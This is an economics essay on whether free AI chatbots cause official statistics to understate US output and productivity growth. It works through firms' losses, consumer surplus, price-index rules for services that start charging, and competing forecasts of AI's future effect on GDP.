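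Syverson says that TFP has followed the same pattern as labour productivity. But economists at the San Francisco Fed find that their TFP index, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, has grown much more slowly than labour productivity since 2022. The two views are partly compatible, because TFP can grow faster than it did in the 2010s and still grow more slowly than labour productivity.

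The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past 70 years into periods of fast and slow growth and estimates which kind the economy is in now. For the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent chance of a fast period when it uses labour productivity and 21 percent when it uses TFP. Its results were also inconclusive for data ending in 1997, when the computer boom had already begun, and labour productivity again gave the higher probability of fast growth. A low probability today is therefore weak evidence against an AI boom.

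Free AI does not explain the gap between labour productivity growth and TFP growth, even though the data include the engineers and chips but not the chatbot's answers. Output is the numerator of both measures, so if recorded output growth is 0.1 percentage points too low, both growth rates are 0.1 points too low and the gap is unchanged. The gap comes from the inputs, mainly the growth of capital per worker.

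Labour productivity also shows no early dip of the kind one might expect from the J-curve. Output per hour fell in 2022, but ChatGPT was not released until that November, and Syverson thinks the swings of the pandemic years came mostly from changes in who was working and how hard. Output per hour then grew by at least 2.2 percent in each of the next three years. The closest thing to a dip is in TFP growth, which fell from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure is preliminary because the Bureau of Labor Statistics has so far calculated that year's capital from 6 broad types of asset instead of the usual 90.

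Recorded productivity growth has not dipped, but that rules out only a large measurement error. If free AI had lowered recorded growth by a few hundredths of a percentage point, the effect would be invisible in figures that move by a point or more from year to year.

### What AI has contributed so far

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far and that the pickup in productivity growth probably reflects factors that came before generative AI. They published in November but did most of the analysis in June. Syverson also notes that the acceleration began when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy, and that it coincided with a rise in business formation and job changes during the pandemic. He does not rule out that AI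 is contributing now.

Harvard economist Jason Furman is slightly more positive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he believes that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, though he calls the signs debatable. He finds a clearer effect on demand. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's model, data centre construction and the accompanying rise in share prices have together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. Such extra demand can raise recorded TFP for a while if firms meet it by working their existing staff and machines harder, which is one reason to adjust for utilisation, as the San Francisco Fed does.

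If AI were behind the pickup, industries that use it heavily should have gained most. The evidence on this is mixed:

- At the Kansas City Fed, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a few industries account for most of the gains since late 2022. Industries with more AI adoption did grow faster, but adoption explains little of the change in the total.
- Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sort industries into three groups by exposure to AI. The most exposed group has higher labour productivity growth, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so AI does not seem to have changed them.
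- Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, find much stronger TFP growth after 2021 in industries that use AI intensively. The result weakens when they change the year in which AI's influence is supposed to begin.

The third finding is hard to attribute to AI because its data end in 2023, when only 4.4 percent of companies reported using AI. Free AI at work could also produce a little of the pattern by itself, because an industry's TFP includes the contribution of unmeasured inputs, as Highfill and Samuels point out.

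### AI companies' losses as a share of GDP

The simplest way to bound the error is to count everything AI companies lose as services they gave away. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion. The $21 billion gap is 0.07 percent of GDP in an economy of about $30 trillion.

But much of the gap is research, which BEA already records as investment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, research contributed more to the growth of business capital from 2019 to 2024 than any other kind of intellectual property, including packaged software. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research in 2025, which leaves about $6 billion of the gap.

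$34 billion − $13 billion − $15 billion = $6 billion, or 0.02 percent of GDP

The losses have grown since. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion and Anthropic's operating loss was $0.6 billion. Four such quarters would total $46 billion.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before subtracting research | $21 billion | $46 billion |
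| As a share of GDP | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Loss after subtracting research | $6 billion | about $13 billion |
| As a share of GDP | 0.02% | 0.04% |

The research figure for 2026 is a guess that assumes research accounts for the same share of the loss as it did at OpenAI in 2025. If BEA has failed to record research done on rented computers, the true shortfall in recorded output is closer to the first row, but the additional shortfall comes from unrecorded investment rather than low prices.

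These shares are errors in the level of output, and the error in growth is smaller. If the loss rose from nothing in late 2022 to 0.15 percent of GDP in autumn 2026, it lowered recorded growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year, or about 0.01 points after subtracting research. Official TFP growth is published to one decimal place, so an error of 0.04 points would change the published number in about two years out of five.

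A loss valued at cost can reasonably be compared with TFP growth, because both concern what firms produce with their labour and capital. Official TFP covers private business outside farming, which is roughly three quarters of GDP, so for this comparison the shares in the table should be about a third larger. After that adjustment, OpenAI's whole gap in 2025 was a little over 0.09 percent of business output. Even if the whole gap had arisen that year and none of it came from research spending, it would explain only about an eighth of the 0.7-point fall in TFP growth.

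The calculation has a serious gap because it misses free AI from Google and Meta, whose large profits on other products keep its cost from appearing as a loss. An estimate based on computing spending includes these companies. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. Their equal split assigns half of each year's total to inference, which rose from about 0.15 to 0.37 percent of GDP. If nobody had paid for any of this AI and only households had used it, recorded growth in 2025 would have been about 0.2 percentage points too low.

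Neither condition is close to true, because firms use a great deal of AI and customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic more in 2025 than the companies spent on inference. The 0.2 points is therefore an upper bound in money terms, and it would still leave most of the fall in TFP growth unexplained.

Better answers for the same money would raise all these figures. If prices fall 41 percent a year, the rate Nakamura and colleagues use, the ceiling rises to almost 0.4 points, but the $6 billion left over at OpenAI adds only about 0.01 points a year. Nakamura and colleagues' own correction to TFP growth, 0.18 points a year since 2022, is larger than the figures based on losses mainly because it covers all kinds of free content, including television and company websites.

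### A year's rise in consumer surplus

The second calculation uses what American users say AI is worth to them. The Stanford estimate of their consumer surplus rose from $116 billion a year in July 2025 to $183 billion in July 2026:

($183 billion − $116 billion) / $30 trillion = 0.22 percent of GDP

With the higher usage rate that surveys found in August 2025, the starting figure would be about $133 billion and the rise about 0.17 percent of GDP.

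This is several times the error implied by OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses, but the two numbers measure different things. The losses include the cost of serving users abroad, and the surplus includes some workplace benefits that GDP already records.

The 0.22 points can be compared with growth in a broader measure of living standards if that measure also includes changes in the surplus from other goods. They cannot be added to TFP growth, which leaves out that surplus.

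### The same argument about the internet

A decade ago, economists debated whether free digital services could explain a measured slowdown in productivity. In the data of the time, US labour productivity growth had fallen from 2.8 percent a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.3 percent between 2005 and 2015. Smartphones, social networks and free maps spread during the slowdown, so some commentators suspected that productivity was still growing quickly and that the statistics understated it.

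Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found that official price indexes understated improvements in computers and communications equipment both before and after 2004, and that the United States made more of this equipment in the earlier period. Suppose the figures miss 10 percentage points of an industry's growth every year. If the industry makes up 2 percent of the economy, measured total growth is 0.2 points too low, and if it shrinks to 1 percent, the error falls to 0.1 points. Correcting the errors in hardware therefore raised growth more before 2004 than after, which made the measured slowdown in labour productivity larger.

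This objection is weaker for AI, because American AI production is growing rapidly. An error that is a constant share of the industry's output would be a rising share of GDP.

Their objection to counting free services applies to AI more directly. They argued that people who use Google or Facebook combine a free tool with their own spare time to produce something for themselves, which can make them better off without making any business more efficient. They also judged these gains too small to make up for slower growth in the market economy. Their argument still allows for counting the cost of running the free service, which is market production, but that cost is small in the calculations above.

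In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2017) tested in four ways whether free digital goods were hiding growth. He first compared countries. If they were, measured productivity growth should have slowed most in countries that used or produced the most information technology. It slowed in dozens of countries, but the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much information technology a country used or produced.

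He then calculated that US output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher had productivity kept growing at its earlier rate, so that much output would have to be missing from the statistics to explain the whole slowdown. Published estimates of the surplus from internet-related technologies fell far short of that, even though surplus is a generous stand-in for missing output. In the third test, he assumed that the missing output came from the industries that make and service information technology. Those industries would have had to grow several times as fast as the statistics showed to explain even a modest part of the $3 trillion.

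The last test compared GDP with the same total calculated from incomes. After 2004 the income figure was usually higher, which might mean that firms were paying workers to make things they then gave away. But the gap began before the slowdown, and it reflected unusually high profits, not high wages. This test is the weakest of the four for a free service, because a firm that pays engineers and sells nothing records a loss that cancels their wages in the income total. Still, unusually high profits are hard to reconcile with firms giving away a large part of what they make.

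Syverson's second test can be repeated for AI by asking how much output the statistics would have to miss if AI had already returned growth to the nearly 3.0 percent of the 1995–2004 boom. Recorded growth is 2.2 percent, so the statistics would have to miss about 0.8 percent of GDP, or $240 billion, in the first year, and roughly another $240 billion in each year after that. The rise in AI's consumer surplus over the past year would cover a little over a quarter of one year's amount. The combined current losses of OpenAI and Anthropic, excluding research spending, would cover less than a fifth, and could be counted only once.

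Comparing countries requires more care with AI than with the internet, because free AI answers to users abroad are missing from American output. A test for missing production should therefore compare countries by how much AI they produce rather than how much they use. The production error should be largest in the United States. But such a test could detect an error of 0.04 points only if nothing else made productivity growth differ between countries.

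Later corrections for free content are small relative to the slowdown, consistent with the findings on the internet. Nakamura and colleagues find that including free content would have raised TFP growth by 0.08 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2022, while labour productivity growth slowed by about 1.5 points. The correction also begins around 1995, nearly a decade before the slowdown, so part of it applies to the preceding boom. They say the correction noticeably reduces the recent slowdown but does not reverse it.

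Measurement mattered more in the case of computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and by Highfill and Samuels's count, economists took about 13 years to agree on how much computers had contributed. The delay arose partly because the boom had not yet happened and partly because the data needed improving. In 1996 BEA changed its formula for real output to reflect buyers' shift towards computers, and in 1999 it began to count software as investment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made more use of price indexes that adjust for quality. Economists then found that making and installing information technology accounted for more than a quarter of US growth in the late 1990s and early 2000s. These changes concerned goods that firms bought and sold, which suggests that better deflators for paid AI could matter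 more than assigning a price to free AI.

### If AI replaces labour

Korinek and McKelvey accept that slow adoption is almost certainly part of the reason AI is hard to find in GDP, and that standard national accounts are adequate for AI at its present size. But they think the measurement error could grow far larger than the one semiconductors or the internet caused, because those technologies needed people to work alongside them and AI may not.

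A search engine helps people only while they use it, so their time limits how much it can do for them. An AI agent could prepare a family's tax return overnight, and a company with enough chips could run millions of agents at once. The amount of output that users don't pay for would then depend on computing capacity, which Korinek and McKelvey estimate has been growing more than threefold a year in the United States.

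When AI replaces labour, output goes unrecorded mainly if households stop buying a service, as with the wills that lawyers used to draft. Suppose free AI takes over tax preparation, tutoring and other services on which households spend $300 billion a year, and it costs $3 billion to run. If the people who did that work find other jobs that produce $300 billion, GDP does not change even though households still receive the old services, so recorded output is too low by about 1 percent.

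Valuing the free AI at cost would restore only $3 billion of this, so the error can exceed the losses of AI companies once AI replaces services that households used to buy. The rest would appear only if the price index treated a tax return prepared by AI as a cheaper version of one prepared by an accountant.

However, if AI can replace labour widely, firms will use it too, and more of its effect will appear in their sales. Korinek and McKelvey themselves expect that if AI became broadly useful across the economy, growth in AI production might feed into ordinary GDP more directly than it does now. The recorded and hidden gains would then both grow, and which grew faster would depend on how much of the work AI took over was work that households used to pay for.

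So far there is little sign of replacement on that scale. Syverson reports that early studies find very little effect on employment in either direction. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later.

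## What happens to recorded productivity when firms start charging

Suppose that 100 million people could use a chatbot that costs the company $15 a month per user to run. Everyone uses it when it is free. As the price rises, the share who subscribe falls in a straight line to zero at $40 a month.

The $15 is far more than a typical free user costs today, but a large cost makes the effects easier to see. OpenAI spent about $4 billion in 2025 on a free tier with hundreds of millions of users, or a few dollars a year for each.

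### One chatbot at five prices

| Monthly price | Subscribers (million) | Yearly spending ($ billion) | Yearly cost of serving them ($ billion) | Consumer surplus ($ billion) | Spending plus surplus, minus cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | 0 | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| $10 | 75 | 9 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 9 |
| $15 | 62.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| $20 | 50 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| $30 | 25 | 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

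At $10 a month, for example, 75 million people each pay $120 a year, or $9 billion in total. The most they would have paid ranges from $10 to $40 a month, so the average subscriber gains $15 a month, and consumer surplus is $13.5 billion a year.

When the company starts charging $15 for the chatbot, recorded value rises because household spending goes from zero to $11.25 billion, but consumer surplus falls by $14.6 billion. Spending is also a poor guide to consumer surplus once people are paying. Households spend $9 billion at both $10 and $30, but consumer surplus is nine times as large at $10.

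The last column shows what the chatbot adds after subtracting the labour and capital it uses. This is highest at $15, where the price equals the cost. The 37.5 million people who leave when the price rises from $0 to $15 valued the service at $7.50 a month on average, but each cost $15 a month to serve. The economy therefore gains about $3.4 billion a year in real terms when they leave, provided the engineers and chips are put to other uses.

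### New output or higher prices

Suppose this chatbot exists in an economy whose labour and capital can produce $1,000 billion of goods a year. While the chatbot is free, it uses $18 billion of those inputs, and statisticians record only the $982 billion of other goods the economy sells. At a price of $15, the chatbot uses $11.25 billion of inputs and earns $11.25 billion. The other $6.75 billion of inputs move to making other goods, raising their output to $988.75 billion. Recorded output in money terms rises 1.8 percent, to $1,000 billion.

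Real output is harder to measure, because statisticians have to decide how much of that rise is a change in price. If they treat the paid chatbot as a new product, they start tracking its price at $15, so the price index does not change and the whole 1.8 percent is recorded as real growth. Labour and capital have not changed, so recorded TFP also rises by 1.8 percent.

If statisticians treat the charge as a rise in the price of something people already had, most of the increase is inflation. Valued at the old prices, the chatbot is worth nothing, and output rises 0.7 percent because the economy makes more of other things. Valued at the new prices, the free chatbot would have been worth $18 billion, and output does not rise. The Fisher formula averages the two and gives growth of about 0.3 percent.

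| How statisticians treat the $15 charge | Recorded inflation | Real growth and TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| As a new product | 0% | 1.8% |
| As a price rise from zero | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| As a continuing service that they already valued at cost | 0% | 0% |

The last row describes accounts that include free services. Nakamura and colleagues leave any AI that users pay for out of their estimate, including a service that has moved from free to paid, because recorded spending already covers it. In the example, these accounts would have counted the free chatbot as $18 billion of consumption, so total output would have been $1,000 billion all along, with no loss and no later recovery.

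The 0.3 percent in the middle row is about $3.4 billion, the same as the real gain from no longer serving people who valued the chatbot at less than it cost to provide. The price-rise treatment therefore measures growth most accurately in the year of the change, but it leaves the level of recorded TFP almost as low as before. Recorded output fell 1.8 percent when the inputs first moved into the free chatbot, and this treatment restores less than a fifth of that.

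The earlier rule that puts the missing output at (*c* − *p*)*q*/*Y* is right for output in money terms. But when the shortfall closes, real output and TFP recover by that amount only if statisticians count the charge as new output.

Even then, a recovery in recorded TFP is a poor guide to whether anyone is better off. If the company shut the chatbot down, all $18 billion of inputs would move elsewhere and recorded output would again rise to $1,000 billion. Recorded TFP would rise by 1.8 percent, just as it did when the company charged $15, but users would have lost a service worth $24 billion a year to them in exchange for $18 billion of other goods.

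The recorded recovery also depends on how the company reaches its final price. Suppose it charges $5 for a year and then $15. Statisticians who treat the chatbot as a new product at $5 record real growth of about 0.8 percent. The later increase is an ordinary price rise and adds less than 0.2 percent. The economy is in the same final state as if the company had charged $15 from the start, but the recorded recovery is only half as large.

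### What price statisticians do when a free product gets a price

Each European Union country compiles a harmonised index of consumer prices (HICP) so that inflation is comparable between countries. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1148* (2020) explicitly requires statisticians to show a price increase when a company starts charging for a product that people previously had free of charge, and a decrease when a paid product becomes free.

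The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/792* (2016) limits the Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices (HICP) to what households buy with money, but it includes spending in "one or both" of the periods that statisticians compare. A chatbot that was free last year and costs $15 this year therefore falls within the index.

The rule is hard to apply because a price that starts at zero has no percentage increase, and because the index weights each price by past spending, which for a free product was also zero. Statisticians could get round this by pricing the free and paid versions together. If 3 percent of users pay $20 and the rest pay nothing, the average price is 60 cents, and any increase from there can be measured as a percentage.

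The rule also covers only an "individual product". A company that starts charging usually replaces the free version with a plan that has higher limits and a better model, rather than charging for the same service. Statisticians then have to judge how much of the price difference reflects better quality, and they may attribute all of it to quality only if they can justify doing so.

Finally, AI subscriptions may be too small to matter. European statisticians must include a product in their sample only if it accounts for at least 0.1% of household spending. AI subscriptions account for about 0.01% in the United States, and if the share is similar in Europe, national statisticians there can leave them out.

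The international guidance is consistent with the EU rule but covers fewer cases. The IMF's *Concepts, Uses, and Classifications of Consumer Price Indices*, a draft chapter of the international manual, deals with services that governments and charities provide free, such as schooling. Statisticians can ignore these services while they are free, because households spend nothing on them. If a government starts to charge, the household's basket costs more, and an index meant to cover such services should capture the increase. The chapter does not extend this to a company that starts charging for something it had been giving away.

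The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has handled free products in two different ways, one of which it applied to school lunches. During the pandemic, American schools served free lunches to far more children than usual, and many of those programmes ended in 2022. That September, the price index for food at workplaces and schools rose 44.9 percent in one month, which BLS attributed to the end of free lunches, according to a BLS release reprinted by The Pine Tree. By the following April, the index for food at elementary and secondary schools was 296 percent higher than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *School Lunches Soar in Price* (2023). Children were eating much the same lunches, so BLS recorded the new charges as inflation.

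The other precedent is school fees. According to its factsheet *Elementary and high school tuition*, BLS does not price most public schools, because they do not charge tuition, and draws its sample from private schools. A school that has always been free is therefore outside the index. If it began to charge, it would presumably enter as a new item, and the index would record no price increase.

A free chatbot looks more like public school than like school lunches. Families had paid for lunches before the pandemic, so lunches were already in the sample when they became free and when they became paid again. ChatGPT was free from its first day. It also has paid plans, and OpenAI would most likely charge more people by restricting the free version until they subscribe. An index that follows the $20 plan would show no price change, because the plan would still cost $20, and all the money from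 new subscribers would count as real growth.

A company's decision to start charging could therefore raise recorded TFP in the United States and appear mostly as inflation in Europe. The American treatment matters more for the productivity figures if the company is resident in the United States, as OpenAI is. But whether recorded productivity recovers at all depends on how price statisticians classify the change.

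### Raising a price that people already pay

The effect is less uncertain for a service that people already buy. Suppose the company in the example had been charging $10, which is below its cost, and raises the price to $15. Spending rises 25 percent, from $9 billion to $11.25 billion, but the price rises 50 percent, so real output of the chatbot falls by a sixth, as does the number of subscribers.

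In money terms, the $4.5 billion shortfall between price and cost disappears. In real terms, total output rises by less than 0.04 percent, or about $0.4 billion, because $2.25 billion of labour and capital moves from serving the users who left to making other goods. If those resources stood idle instead, real output would fall by about 0.2 percent until they were used elsewhere.

A price increase on an underpriced service therefore does almost nothing for recorded TFP, even when the service had been selling well below cost. A common forecast is that AI companies will raise prices on subscribers who use a lot of computing. If they raise the advertised price, statisticians will record inflation. They could instead leave the price at $200 and tighten the weekly limits, which gives the customer less for the same money. A careful index would also count this as a price increase, and the EU rules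 treat a change in a tariff's conditions as a price change. An index that followed only the advertised price would not capture it, and recorded output would be too high.

Falling costs raise recorded TFP. If the chatbot stays free and the cost of serving each user drops from $15 to $5 a month, $12 billion of inputs move to making other goods. Recorded output rises by $12 billion, and the whole increase is real.

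### Business customers

Most of the growth in AI companies' revenue comes from businesses, and charging them has little effect on total recorded productivity. If the software designer in an earlier example starts paying for the AI code generator, value added moves from the designer to the AI provider, and GDP does not change. The designer's recorded productivity falls to its true level and the provider's rises, but total productivity was already measured correctly.

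It does not matter much whether statisticians treat such a charge as a new product or a price rise, as long as they apply the same price index to the AI company's sales and the customer's purchases. Treating it as a price rise leaves real output and real inputs unchanged, while treating it as a new product raises both by the same amount.

Government offices are an exception. Statisticians value a government office's output at what it costs to run, so if a council gets an extra $10 million to pay for its AI, recorded output rises by $10 million even if the staff do nothing differently. If the council has to cut $10 million elsewhere, recorded output does not change.

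Foreign companies are the other exception. When an American AI company starts to charge a German bank $10 million a year, the payment is an American export and a German import. American GDP rises by $10 million, and German GDP falls by the same amount because the bank has bought more from abroad, so world GDP is unchanged. Charging business users could therefore raise recorded TFP somewhat in the United States, but part of that gain would be matched by lower recorded TFP elsewhere.

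### Software prices in 2026

Software companies have started to charge households for AI, often by adding it to an existing program and raising the price. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Together with higher prices for data centre parts, the increase has been large enough to push up headline inflation.

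*AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun 2026) reports that the price index for household software and accessories rose 14.5 percent in the year to May 2026, the largest increase since the series began in 1977. The category makes up a little over 1 percent of household spending, but it added more than 0.15 percentage points to inflation.

When the extra money pays for better software, charging for AI can lower recorded productivity rather than restore it. If a company raises a program's price to cover the computing behind a new assistant, the whole increase can be recorded as inflation, so real output stays flat. Recorded TFP then falls because the economy is using more chips to produce the same measured output.

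Barbarino and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by comparing three companies' models from around November 2025 with the versions available by March 2026. Across 117 benchmark results, they found an average improvement of 39 percent. A typical household gets much less than that out of its software, since few people need it to do advanced mathematics. The researchers therefore assumed that only a quarter of the improvement reached consumer software.

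On that assumption, and after removing flash drives and other storage products, the index rose at an annual rate of 22 percent over those four months instead of the official 73 percent. If half of the improvement reached consumers, the annual rate would be about 1 percent. The result depends heavily on this share, which nobody has measured.

The 22 percent figure can be used to estimate the effect on output. Over the four months, the official index rose about 20 percent, and the corrected one would have risen about 7 percent. Real software purchases would then be about 12 percent higher than the official figures show. The difference is about 0.1 percent of household spending, or a little under 0.1 percent of GDP. That is slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's spending and its revenue in 2025, although part of the correction is for storage products rather than AI.

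Even this may be too high. Software accounts for 1.2 percent of the consumption index that the Federal Reserve watches, excluding food and energy, but only 0.035 percent of the equivalent consumer price index. The larger weight comes from what companies say they sell to individuals, and the smaller one from what households say they buy. Barbarino and colleagues cite a suggestion from Goldman Sachs that the larger figure includes programs people buy for work. If so, some of what is recorded as household purchases is intermediate inputs, and an error in their price has less effect on GDP.

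The surge has since eased. In the BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2026) release for October, prices of computer software and accessories fell 2.2 percent in August, rose 0.4 percent in September and fell 1.5 percent in October. These small changes don't reverse a 20 percent increase, but they suggest companies are not raising prices every month to cover the cost of AI.

BEA also changed its method at the end of September 2026, replacing the consumer price index for this category with a composite of several indexes that better matches what the category contains. Analysts quoted in FXStreet's *New inflation methodology, same-ish result* (2026) expected that autumn's changes, which also covered other categories, to lower annual inflation excluding food and energy by about 0.2 points in total. With spending unchanged, lower recorded inflation means higher real consumption. A revision like this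 can raise recorded TFP without any change in what companies produce or what customers pay, and its effect could easily be larger than that of AI companies ending their subsidies.

### A recovery that happens once

In the year when the company in the example first charges $15, recorded TFP rises by at most 1.8 percent. The next year the price and the subscribers are the same, so growth from this source is zero. Recorded TFP stays at the higher level, where it should have been already. For it to rise another 1.8 percent this way, some other company would have to start charging for $18 billion of services that it had been giving away.

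Raising the price above cost can push recorded output in money terms past $1,000 billion, but only slightly. Output peaks at a price of $27.50, where the company earns $4.7 billion more than its costs, and falls at higher prices because too many people leave. Statisticians would also count the price increase from $15 to $27.50 as inflation.

The gain in recorded output when firms start charging can't be bigger than the loss that came before it. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were losing money at an annual rate of 0.15 percent of US GDP, or about 0.04 percent after a rough deduction for research. If their customers took over that whole cost during the next three years, and statisticians counted every dollar as new output, recorded growth would be 0.01 to 0.05 percentage points a year higher for those three years. Most households will probably see more advertisements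 instead of a bill, in which case even this small gain would not appear.

The later phase of the J-curve can last longer than the effect of firms starting to charge, because firms that have reorganised around AI keep producing more from the same recorded inputs for as long as their new routines are useful. If recorded TFP growth were one percentage point higher for ten years, almost none of the rise could come from companies charging more for what they already provide.

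The gap can also reopen. A company that starts charging for its chatbot may launch a free video generator the same year, and the inputs used to produce the generator would lower recorded TFP.

### If AI prices start to follow wages

Korinek and McKelvey expect a much larger jump in the statistics, for a different reason. AI prices are falling nearly as fast as output is growing, so they compare the AI sector to a country that exports more and more of a product but earns little from the extra production because the price keeps collapsing.

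Korinek and McKelvey think growth in AI production could begin to show up in the headline figures, "potentially abruptly", when AI becomes useful across the economy. Buyers now compare a new model with the last one, which makes the price of a given ability fall quickly. A firm deciding whether to hire someone would instead compare the AI with a salary, and Korinek and McKelvey write that the fall in prices might then slow or even reverse.

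Suppose the quantity of AI triples every year while its price falls 60 percent. Spending grows by a fifth each year, and few people outside the industry notice. If the price stops falling, spending triples each year instead. The AI sector, which Korinek and McKelvey estimate was about 0.8 percent of the US economy in 2025, would reach roughly 2.5 percent after one year and 7.5 percent after two. They worry that a central bank used to slow growth and falling inflation would be unprepared.

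For this to happen, the price of AI would have to follow wages rather than the cost of computing. Suppose a firm pays a person $100 for a task that AI can do with $1 of computing. The firm will pay up to $100 for the AI, but if several AI companies have spare chips, they will undercut each other until the price is near $1. The price stays near $100 only if there are too few chips for all the work people want done, or if one company is far ahead of the rest.

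For GDP to rise, the people whose work AI takes over would also have to produce something else. If a firm pays an AI company $100 for a task that used to cost $100 in wages, the firm sells no more than before. The AI company makes $99 of profit, the worker loses $100 of pay, and GDP rises only when the worker finds another job. If many workers didn't find other jobs, income would shift abruptly from workers to AI companies, while total output might hardly change.

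A jump in GDP would not necessarily be a jump in TFP either. Productivity statisticians count chips as capital and weight them by the income they earn. If chips earn 1 percent of all income and their number triples, they add about 2 percent to output, which statisticians attribute to capital. Labour productivity would rise sharply, but TFP would rise only to the extent that better models got more out of each chip, and some of that gain would count as a return on research.

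If more chips do more work and displaced people find new jobs, the economy is producing more. This is not a recovery from pricing in the earlier sense, because prices that stopped falling would only make the extra production easier to see in money terms.

### If powerful technologies vanish from GDP

Adair Turner, a former chair of Britain's financial regulator, expects the reverse. In an essay in Gulf Times, he argues that "the more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP." His example is a drug that goes off patent. Other companies start to make it, the price falls towards the cost of production, and a treatment that once brought in billions of dollars adds almost nothing to GDP, even though it cures as many people as before.

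As an extreme case, Turner imagines a drug in 2070 that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health and is made in automated factories running on cheap fusion power. It would count for almost nothing in global GDP. He expects much of AI's benefit to reach people almost free in the same way.

His other reason is that a large share of economic activity is a contest in which one side's gain is another's loss. If two opposing law firms both use AI to search every precedent, or two rival companies both use it to write better advertisements, neither side gains an advantage. The AI uses up labour and chips without adding to output, so recorded TFP correctly falls.

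Turner's argument about prices holds only if suppliers compete strongly and customers buy little more as the price falls. If a price drops by 90 percent, total spending shrinks only if people buy less than ten times as much as before. Drugs can meet the second condition, because a patient needs one course however cheap it is. Demand for AI has behaved differently so far. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, American spending on AI computing more than doubled in both 2024 and 2025 while prices fell sharply.

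He also confuses nominal GDP with real GDP. When a drug goes off patent and its sales fall from $10 billion to $1 billion, its share of spending collapses. But the price index also falls, so real output of the drug does not. A technology disappears from real growth only if it is almost free from the start, as the imaginary drug would be, or if the price index misses the fall in price. This exception also applies to free chatbots, and it is the strongest part of his case.

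Even the drug of 2070 would affect the recorded figures. Hospitals would have far fewer patients, so recorded health spending would fall until doctors and nurses found other work. People who stayed healthy to a hundred could also work longer, and their output would count as usual. Turner says that no wave of computing technology has yet had a measurable effect on medium-term growth. That is hard to reconcile with the American boom of 1995 to 2004, when information technology drove a good part of growth.

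The two forecasts differ mainly on how scarce chips will be. If chips stay scarce compared with the work that people want AI to do, the price of AI can approach the wage for that work, as Korinek and McKelvey expect. If chips become plentiful, competition will push the price down to the cost of running them, as with Turner's drug.

The 2026 evidence on AI prices is mixed. Rents for Nvidia's H100 chips rose, and Zhu's quality-adjusted index of AI prices stopped falling between January and July. Korinek and McKelvey themselves mention more expensive computing and the rapid growth of business use as reasons why rapidly falling prices may hide less of AI's growth from now on. But OpenAI then cut its prices sharply in the third quarter, and the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year on average over the past three years.
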